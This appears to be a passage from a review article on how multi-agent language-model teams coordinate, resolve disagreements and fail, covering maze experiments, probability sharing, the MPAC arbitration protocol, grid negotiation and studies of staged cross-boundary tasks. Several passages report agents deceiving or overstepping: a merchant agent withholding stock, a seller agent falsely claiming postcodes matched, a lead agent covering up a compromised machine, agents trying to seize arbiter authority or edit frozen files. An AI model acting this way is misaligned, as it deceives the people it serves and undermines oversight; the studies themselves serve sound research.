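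### Which objections to trust

In one of the mazes, two copies of Grok 3 agreed to move into a wall. One wrote positions with the row first and the other with the column first, and neither mentioned it. The second agent's map showed a wall directly below the start, but when it reported the wall's position, the first agent misread it as the cell to the right of the start. The first agent's own map showed that cell as clear, but it disregarded its map and apologised for having suggested going there. It had also wrongly reported that the cell below the start was clear, so both agreed to move down.

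This was an apparent conflict, much like the one over Ana and Ben's domino, and one question about notation could have resolved it. The agents resolved it openly and politely, but their answer was wrong. Requiring both agents to agree protects a team only if at least one of them holds to the information it has.

In another maze, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved a disagreement. Grok-3-mini proposed moving to a cell, and Gemini objected that its map showed a wall there. Grok-3-mini replied that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed a clear path. Gemini rechecked its map and admitted misreading it. The shared map gave the pair something to check, which the two robots discussing the kettle lacked.

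Wang and colleagues give a similar pair of cases from the job tasks. In one, a lone agent calculated that three jobs would take a worker seven units of time when only six were available, then assigned all three anyway. In the team version of this task, workers rejected proposals that exceeded their own limits. Each worker was the best authority on its own time, so its objection was well founded.

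In the other case, the three agents could see 63, 74 and 204 units of the shared ingredients, 341 in total. A calculation tool proposed a plan that fitted the total, but the two workers objected because it needed more than they could see. The leader could see far more than either worker and had the sole right to decide, but it accepted their objection, and the team never reached a valid plan. Both workers had mistaken the units they could see for the total, but their objections looked like independent support for each other.

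A useful test is whether the objector's own evidence settles the point. A worker's time limit is enough to rule out a plan, but a fragment of a budget isn't. Similarly, Ana can't rule out a domino when she sees only one end of a block.

On the same task, a team of agents without the tool planned for the tightest budget they could imagine, and all confirmed a small set of jobs. Their plan was valid but cautious. A team can therefore also fail by agreeing on too cautious a plan, which counting right and wrong answers would not reveal.

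GPT-5.1 teams were particularly unlikely to rely on the tool. On the job tasks, the tool's last suggestion averaged 96.7% of the maximum, but the teams never adopted it exactly and scored 76.1%. Wang and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate mechanisms and don't count how often discussion corrected or spread errors.

Davidson and colleagues used two language models to label conversations from 53 pairings, and found a disagreement in about half of them. After adjusting for the models' strength and developer, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were copies of the same model. Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better teamwork. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48, partly because they kept confirming the last move instead of proposing the next one, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 together when Gemini started. The comparison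 is a little unfair to the two copies, because they sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle.

### Letting the stronger model begin

When the two models differ in ability, the order in which they speak can matter a great deal.

| Pair | Stronger model starts | Weaker model starts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
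| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The stronger model here is the one that scores higher when paired with a copy of itself, so Grok-3-mini counts as stronger than GPT-4.1. The third pair shows that order doesn't always matter.

In sample openings from Davidson and colleagues, o3 lists every cell on its map with coordinates, explains which number is the row, and asks about two particular cells. GPT-4.1-mini describes its immediate surroundings and asks what its partner can see. If GPT-4.1-mini goes first, o3 partly copies its style. It still proposes coordinates, but it no longer shares its whole map and plans only a step or two ahead. GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, also copies o3's habits when o3 starts, which helps the pair.

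To test the effect of the opening message alone, one experiment had o3 write it and then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. The message substantially raised the scores of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It couldn't have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the map. When o3 joined after two weak models had exchanged several messages, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

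Across the 53 pairings, pairs that shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal also tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). But stronger models do more of this, and language models assigned the labels, so the replacement experiment is better evidence that the opening itself affects scores.

Even with a good opening, o3 paired with GPT-4.1-mini scored lower than two copies of o3. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, since o3 could veto any bad move. But the veto helps only if o3 knows the move is bad, and o3 relies on its partner for half of the map. If GPT-4.1-mini misreports a cell, o3 cannot check it.

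### Sending odds instead of a choice

Sharing a whole map takes many words, and agents with large files or camera feeds can't always share them in full. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compared two kinds of short message, one giving the agent's choice of best action and the other giving a probability for each possible action.

This invented example has the same structure as their simplest one. A shortcut is open if at least one of two gates is unlocked. Ana can see one gate and Ben the other. Both gates are locked 20% of the time, and the other three combinations are equally likely, at about 27% each. If Ana's gate is unlocked, she knows that the shortcut is open. If it is locked, there is a 57% chance that Ben's is unlocked, so she recommends the shortcut anyway. Ben reasons the same way.

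Ana and Ben therefore always agree, and they are wrong one time in five. More rounds of recommendations wouldn't help, and neither would a vote, which would always be unanimous. But if Ana gives her probability, it will be either 100% or 57%, so Ben can tell which gate she is looking at, and together they will never be wrong.

Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for longer conversations. Two agents hold alternate items from a list of bits $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_K$, each of which is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The first speaker knows the odd-numbered bits and the second knows the even-numbered ones. Given all the bits, the probability that action 1 is correct (rather than action 0) is

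$$p^* = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j S_j, \qquad S_j = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to less than one half. Every term after the first depends on bits from both agents, so neither can calculate $p^*$ alone. If the agents exchange probabilities, and the weights are such that each probability reveals the products so far, every message adds one more term:

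$$p_k = p_{k-1} + \alpha_k S_k$$

Suppose the bits are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, with weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The first speaker says 0.70. The second knows that the next bit is negative and says 0.55. The first speaker now works out that bit, adds the third term and gets 0.45, so the better choice is action 0.

If they exchange only actions, the first speaker says "1". The second also says "1", because 0.55 is more than half. The first speaker would have heard "1" whatever the second bit was, so it learns nothing and repeats its answer. They agree on the less likely action, which happens in a quarter of all cases with these weights.

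The proof assumes that each agent reports exactly the right probability. Language models often don't, so Shi and colleagues tried the idea on mazes like those of Davidson and colleagues. For each move, two agents took turns for four rounds, and the last speaker's preferred move counted. A maze counted as solved only if every move was correct.

Simply asking for probabilities didn't help much. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, probabilities worked about as well as proposed moves, or worse. GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly. The probabilities weren't *calibrated*, meaning that moves given a 70% probability, for example, weren't correct about 70% of the time.

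A small program, trained on 100 mazes with known solutions, corrected each agent's probabilities before its partner saw them. The program took the partner's previous message into account because an agent may simply repeat what it has just been told. After four rounds, each of the four models solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the uncorrected ones.

Some of this improvement does not come from sharing information. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so 97% of the correct moves are down or right. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which is some evidence that the agents were using each other's uncertainty.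 Mazes that run in every direction would test this better.

### When agents agree, how often are they right?

The main results of these studies don't answer this directly, partly because only some of the tasks require the agents to agree.

| Study | How a decision is made | Closest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dongre and Hakkani-Tür | Each agent chooses its own actions | 53% of tasks succeeded when messages cost a turn |
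| Wang and colleagues | An agent accepts a menu, or the leader assigns the jobs | 7% to 100% of numerical menus were valid, depending on the model |
| Davidson and colleagues | Both agents approve every move | Two copies scored 0.39 (GPT-4.1-mini) or 0.88 (o3) |
| Shi and colleagues | The last speaker's choice counts | Success at least doubled after correction |

The menus come closest. The published procedure implies that teams that ran out of time count as failures. If so, the overall share of valid menus is a minimum for the share of accepted menus that were valid. So at least 92% of the numerical menus that DeepSeek-V3.2 teams accepted were valid, as were all those accepted by GPT-5.1 teams. For GPT-5.1 with written descriptions, the minimum is only 60%. Agreement between the same two agents can thus be good evidence of a valid result in one task and poor evidence in another.

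A better way to judge discussion is to record each agent's answer before and after it. If a share $q$ of answers are right beforehand, discussion spoils a share $s$ of those, and it repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones, the share that is right afterwards is

$$q(1-s) + (1-q)r$$

An agent that starts out right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Discussion then helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils. When facts are divided among agents, they usually start with a much lower accuracy $q$ and have more to gain.

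The headline scores show only the net effect of talking. The household robots' drop from 36 successes to 27 could mean that talking spoiled nine tasks and repaired none, or that it spoiled fifteen and repaired six. Talking did repair at least one of the tasks that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür ran, since it raised the toy-pineapple task from 33% of its goals to all of them.

Discussion should also be more accurate than a majority vote. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78% of the time, so a discussion that raised accuracy from 70% to 75% would still be worse than voting. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so a vote among them would gain less. When the facts are divided among the agents, as with the two gates, a vote may gain nothing.

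None of these four experiments included a plain vote among the agents. The closest was a test in which Shi and colleagues asked one agent the same question ten times and sent its partner the spread of answers. This worked better than sending a single stated probability with GPT-4.1-mini, but not with GPT-5.4-nano. Discussion doesn't reliably pool facts that are divided among agents, since the HiddenBench teams that Liu and colleagues tested solved only a quarter of their tasks after an ordinary discussion.

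### Why the results seem to clash

Talking made the household robots perform worse but helped the job teams whose members all had the facts. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different baselines. The robots were compared with a silent pair, which could do well because it could look around the house. The job teams were compared with a single agent that had only one attempt. In the mazes and menus, a silent team could only guess at the hidden facts, and the drop in scores is relative to an agent that had been told everything.

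Longer messages seem to help in one study, where a detailed opening from o3 improved the maze scores, and hurt in another, where robots that wrote more text finished fewer tasks. The content probably matters more than the length. In its opening, o3 described its own map, which it could do accurately, and its partner could refer back to the description. Many of the robots' messages repeated earlier updates or reported progress that neither agent had checked.

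The results conflict most sharply on free conversation in the mazes. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, but the same model solved almost no mazes when Shi and colleagues let agents read each other's full responses. GPT-5.4-nano also solved almost none, although it solves over 85% when it can see the whole map.

Scoring could explain much of the difference. In an eight-step maze, a pair that chose each move correctly 78% of the time would get about 38% of the way on average before its first mistake, but would complete only 14% of mazes. The conversations also differed. Davidson and colleagues gave agents up to 50 turns and the whole dialogue so far, while Shi and colleagues allowed four rounds per move and passed on the previous agent's response. Their mazes also had only one correct route, so a pair had no alternative if it took a wrong turn.

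## Trials of arbitration rules and logs of running systems

An arbitration rule written into a prompt works only if the model follows it. The policy text that Yang and colleagues added to their prompts helped one model and hurt another. MPAC, the protocol of Qian and colleagues, enforces rules through a separate program instead of relying on the model. This program, the coordinator, receives every agent's plans and edits and rejects any that break the session's rules.

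### One conflict, from announcement to settlement

As described earlier, Alice's agent is fixing a security bug and Bob's is removing duplicated code, partly in the same files. In the protocol's strict mode, each agent must announce its goal and the files it plans to touch before it edits anything. The coordinator compares the two lists, finds two files that appear on both, and issues a conflict report. The report lists the agents involved and the conflict's identifier, category (overlapping scope) and severity (medium).

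Each agent can mark the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and give its reasons. In the demonstration by Qian and colleagues, Alice's agent argued that the bug was critical and should be fixed first, and Bob's agent agreed to wait. Bob's agent then submitted an edit based on the old files. Every edit includes a fingerprint of the files it started from, so the coordinator could tell that the files had changed and rejected the edit. Bob's agent fetched Alice's version, redid its work and tried again.

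If the two agents had not agreed, either could have referred the conflict to an arbiter. The session's policy determines who can be an arbiter, and the coordinator ignores decisions from anyone without that authority. In another demonstration, two agents disputed an overlap, and a third agent, prompted to act as a judge, made a binding decision. If nobody decides before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the contested files so that they can't be edited further. This may leave the agents stuck, but it prevents either from silently overwriting the other's work.

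The coordinator can only compare what the agents declare. If Alice's fix changes how a function works, it may break code in a file she didn't list, and the coordinator will find no overlap. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which could let through the plausible but inconsistent code that worries them most.

A reported overlap also doesn't show whether the principals' goals are compatible. Alice and Bob have compatible goals, but in a third demonstration, agents represented a family of three who wanted different holidays. The father's agent claimed the second and third days for camping, and the mother's claimed the second for a guesthouse. The coordinator reported an overlap, as it had for the code. The agents settled on the guesthouse for the second day and camping for the third, which sounds reasonable, but nobody measured how much each family member cared about what they gave up.

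### What the speed test compared

Qian and colleagues also timed three Claude agents as they reviewed a code change that affected three connected modules. In the baseline, the agents worked one after another and dealt with conflicts afterwards. With MPAC, they announced their plans and worked in parallel.

| | Baseline | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| Time spent on the agents' decisions, added together | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
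| Time spent on coordination, added together | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

The agents finished almost five times as fast with MPAC, but this is one run of one task, and the MPAC agents both announced their plans and worked in parallel. If the baseline agents had also started together, and their decisions had taken equally long, they would have needed only about 21 seconds plus the time to resolve any clashes. Comparing MPAC with that baseline would show whether announcing plans saves time or whether most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Qian and colleagues also don't report whether the reviews were equally good.

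The software itself has had more testing. Of its 223 automated tests, 66 cover attempts to get around the rules, such as an agent appointing itself arbiter or leaving out an optional field to edit a frozen file. These tests support the claim that the coordinator enforces authority, but they can't show whether the arbiter decides well. The protocol still has only partial defences against an agent that lies.

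### Two agents and one set of batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated power grid on which one agent tries to keep costs down and another tries to preserve reserves. In the hour studied, the cost agent wanted to run the diesel generators at 0.6 MW and discharge the batteries at 0.3375 MW. The resilience agent wanted the generators off and the batteries charging at the same rate. This was a conflict of goals. Alice's and Bob's agents could take turns, but these two plans couldn't be carried out together because a battery can't charge and discharge at the same time.

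Both agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and neither had to reveal the formula for its objective. Poudel and colleagues compared three ways to settle the conflict. In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In structured mediation, a third agent collected their offers and proposed compromises. In procedural deconfliction, an ordinary program calculated each compromise as a weighted average of the requests:

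$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\, x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{d(x_{i,0},\, c_{k-1})}{d(x_{i,k},\, c_{k-1})}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s request in round $k$, $c_{k-1}$ is the previous compromise, and $d$ is the distance between them. All weights start at 1. An agent's weight then grows as its request gets closer to the compromise, which Poudel and colleagues intend as a reward for flexibility.

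It isn't always a reward, though. Suppose there is only one battery. The cost agent wants to discharge it at 100 kW and the resilience agent wants to charge it at 100 kW, so the first compromise is zero. The cost agent then comes down to 80, while the resilience agent comes down to 20. Their weights are 100/80 = 1.25 and 100/20 = 5, and the new compromise is

$$\frac{1.25 \times 80 - 5 \times 20}{6.25} = 0$$

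With equal weights, the compromise would have moved to 30 kW of discharge, so the formula stops the stubborn agent from gaining. The flexible agent doesn't gain either, because its weight is four times as large but its request is only a quarter as far from the middle. With several devices, the compromise can move, because each agent can give way on the devices it cares about less.

The table shows how well each agent did on average, where 1 is its best possible outcome and 0 its worst.

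| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural deconfliction | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint, although mediation barely helped the cost agent. Bilateral negotiation did well because the agents could trade concessions. In one trial they agreed to use no diesel, as the resilience agent wanted, and to discharge the batteries modestly, which mattered more to the cost agent.

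Poudel and colleagues report how many rounds one randomly chosen trial of each method took. Bilateral negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The procedural trial hadn't reached consensus after ten rounds because the resilience agent would not let the batteries discharge, so the program imposed its last compromise. One trial per method can't show which method reaches agreement most reliably.

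The paper reports "20 total trials" in one place and 20 per method in another. Either way, every trial used the same hour of the same simulated day, so the repeats show how much the model's behaviour varies but not how the methods would compare on a day with different prices or demand.

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes fairer and more consistent but less efficient. On average, however, both agents did better under bilateral negotiation than under the procedural method, and the gap between the two agents was 0.07 under both methods. Bilateral negotiation was probably unfair in individual trials, which favoured one side or the other and partly cancelled out in the averages. Principals who share a battery every day might accept that, since they would win some days and lose others. For a single important decision, they might prefer the more predictable formula.

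The trial also didn't test whether agents would exaggerate. In the one-battery example, a cost agent that exaggerated by opening with 200 kW would move the first compromise from zero to 50 kW. But in the simulation, both agents' preferred settings were already at the equipment's limits, and the published instructions told the cost agent to open with its calculated optimum. They also warned the agent that it would "not be considered in the future" if it didn't reach a deal within ten rounds, so its willingness to compromise came partly from the prompt.

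### Objections that changed nothing

Agents in everyday work may conceal facts or fail to ask for them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served different principals and had private files, tools and instructions. The agents used commercial coding tools with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 488 scenarios were staged. The logs record both what each agent did in its own workspace and what it told the others, so the researchers could check a claim such as "I have no access" against the agent's actions.

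In one scenario, a shopping agent tried to buy eight tents. The merchant's agent claimed that only two were left and that restocking the rest would take 18 days. The shopping agent pointed out that this contradicted the merchant's public shipping board, but the merchant's agent withheld the fact that 40 tents were in the warehouse. The shopping agent gave up and bought nothing.

In another scenario, an escrow platform's agent had a written rule for arbitrating between a buyer and a seller, who had given the platform different tracking numbers for a parcel. The buyer could get a refund only if the seller's parcel had gone to a different postcode from the one on the order. The seller's agent claimed that the postcodes matched, although its own record showed that they didn't. The rule was clear enough, but the platform's agent accepted the false claim and held the money.

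Unequal authority also caused trouble. In a staged security incident, an analyst's agent had evidence that one machine was compromised, but the lead agent, which had private instructions to cover this up, isolated a different machine. The analyst's agent objected, but the lead refused to change its decision. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as a contradiction that the analyst's agent detected but did not act on, partly because its report still listed the wrong machine as "contained". But the lead had said it isolated that machine, so the entry may have been accurate. The analyst's agent described the compromised machine elsewhere in the report and may have done all that its authority allowed.

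Lead agents often lacked information because they never asked for it, not because another agent withheld it. In legal tasks, they described documents as "not provided" when another agent on their contact list had them. Whether they contacted the other agents depended heavily on whether the task named the documents those agents held. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

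They explicitly limit their claims to which failures occur, not how often. One of their few counts comes from contract negotiations, where 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%) missed available gains even though both sides had filed matching contracts. In another negotiation, the two sides agreed on a payment of $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, although the vendor's agent had disclosed information its principal wanted to keep secret. A log that recorded only whether the parties agreed would show all of these as successes.

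### Failure rates from debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report failure rates, but for debates in which all the agents try to answer the same question. They labelled 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to correct a mistake, and in 83.4% there was a problem with how the group reached its decision, such as agreeing too early.

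The first figure is of limited use, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. After adjustment for the mix of tasks, agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap in early agreement, since the model that labelled the successful debates was not given their outcomes, while the procedure for failed debates started from summaries of the failure.

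Pitre and colleagues also compared different team designs on the same questions. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Organising them in a hierarchy made them switch answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. So a hierarchy may help a team settle on an answer without making that answer more likely to be right, at least when the disagreement is about facts.

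None of these studies reliably measures how often agents with different principals ignore input, withhold information or face unclear authority. The agents in the debates don't have separate principals, and the staged scenarios aren't a representative sample of real work.

### How well people agree on what went wrong

Even a representative sample would be of limited use if people disagreed about how to interpret the logs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) takes its categories from a list of 14 kinds of multi-agent failure that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Three annotators worked independently, and a fourth reviewed their labels and made the final decision. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses logs from 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents.

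| Material | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Failed debates | Broad kinds of failure | 0.82 (Jaccard) |
| Failed debates | Detailed kinds of failure | 0.73 (Jaccard) |
| Failed team tasks | Main kind of failure | 0.62 (kappa) |
| Failed team tasks | Exact step that failed | 74% (all three annotators) |
| Real coding sessions | All labels | 78% (exact match) |
| Real coding sessions | Cause of the problem | 65% (exact match) |

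These numbers aren't directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, while exact match and Jaccard, which measures the overlap between two sets of labels, do not. The kappa of 0.62 suggests that annotators who have practised together still often differ on the main reason for a failure. In the coding sessions, people agreed less on causes (65%) than on symptoms (79%). This makes unclear authority hard to count reliably, because it is a cause and the log may show only its effects.

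The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed inconsistent cases until they were unanimous. This may well produce better labels, but it doesn't show how often they would have agreed on their own.

Many failures also leave no error message. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were answers that looked plausible but were unusable when someone read them. A company that monitors only crashes and rejected edits would miss most failures of this kind, and probably most cases where an agent chooses between principals without saying so.

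### Assistants that several people share

Each of the real coding sessions involves one developer and an agent, so they don't show what happens when two developers disagree. According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their user, many current assistants are still organised around one person.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups chose a candidate with a language model as facilitator. A facilitator shared by the whole group was better at bringing out information about the best candidate than separate facilitators for each person or no facilitator. In half of the groups with a shared facilitator, two or three participants had access to everything that made this candidate exceptional. The experiment is encouraging for conflicts that come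 from partial information, but the participants were pooling facts rather than giving the model incompatible orders.

No sound field study seems to have measured how often an assistant's principals give it conflicting instructions, or how those conflicts end, though one may exist that is hard to find. Privacy is one obstacle, since companies and researchers seldom release large logs of group chats (*GroupGPT*, 2026).

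A protocol like MPAC could make this measurement easier, because it records each conflict, each agent's position and who made the final decision. A company could report how many conflicts its agents settled by agreement, sent to an arbiter or ended with frozen files, without publishing what anyone wrote. It would still need people to read a random sample of sessions with no reported conflict, to estimate how many conflicts the coordinator missed. It would also have to ask the principals privately whether they knew about the decision and accepted it, because an agent can accept a settlement that its principal would have rejected.
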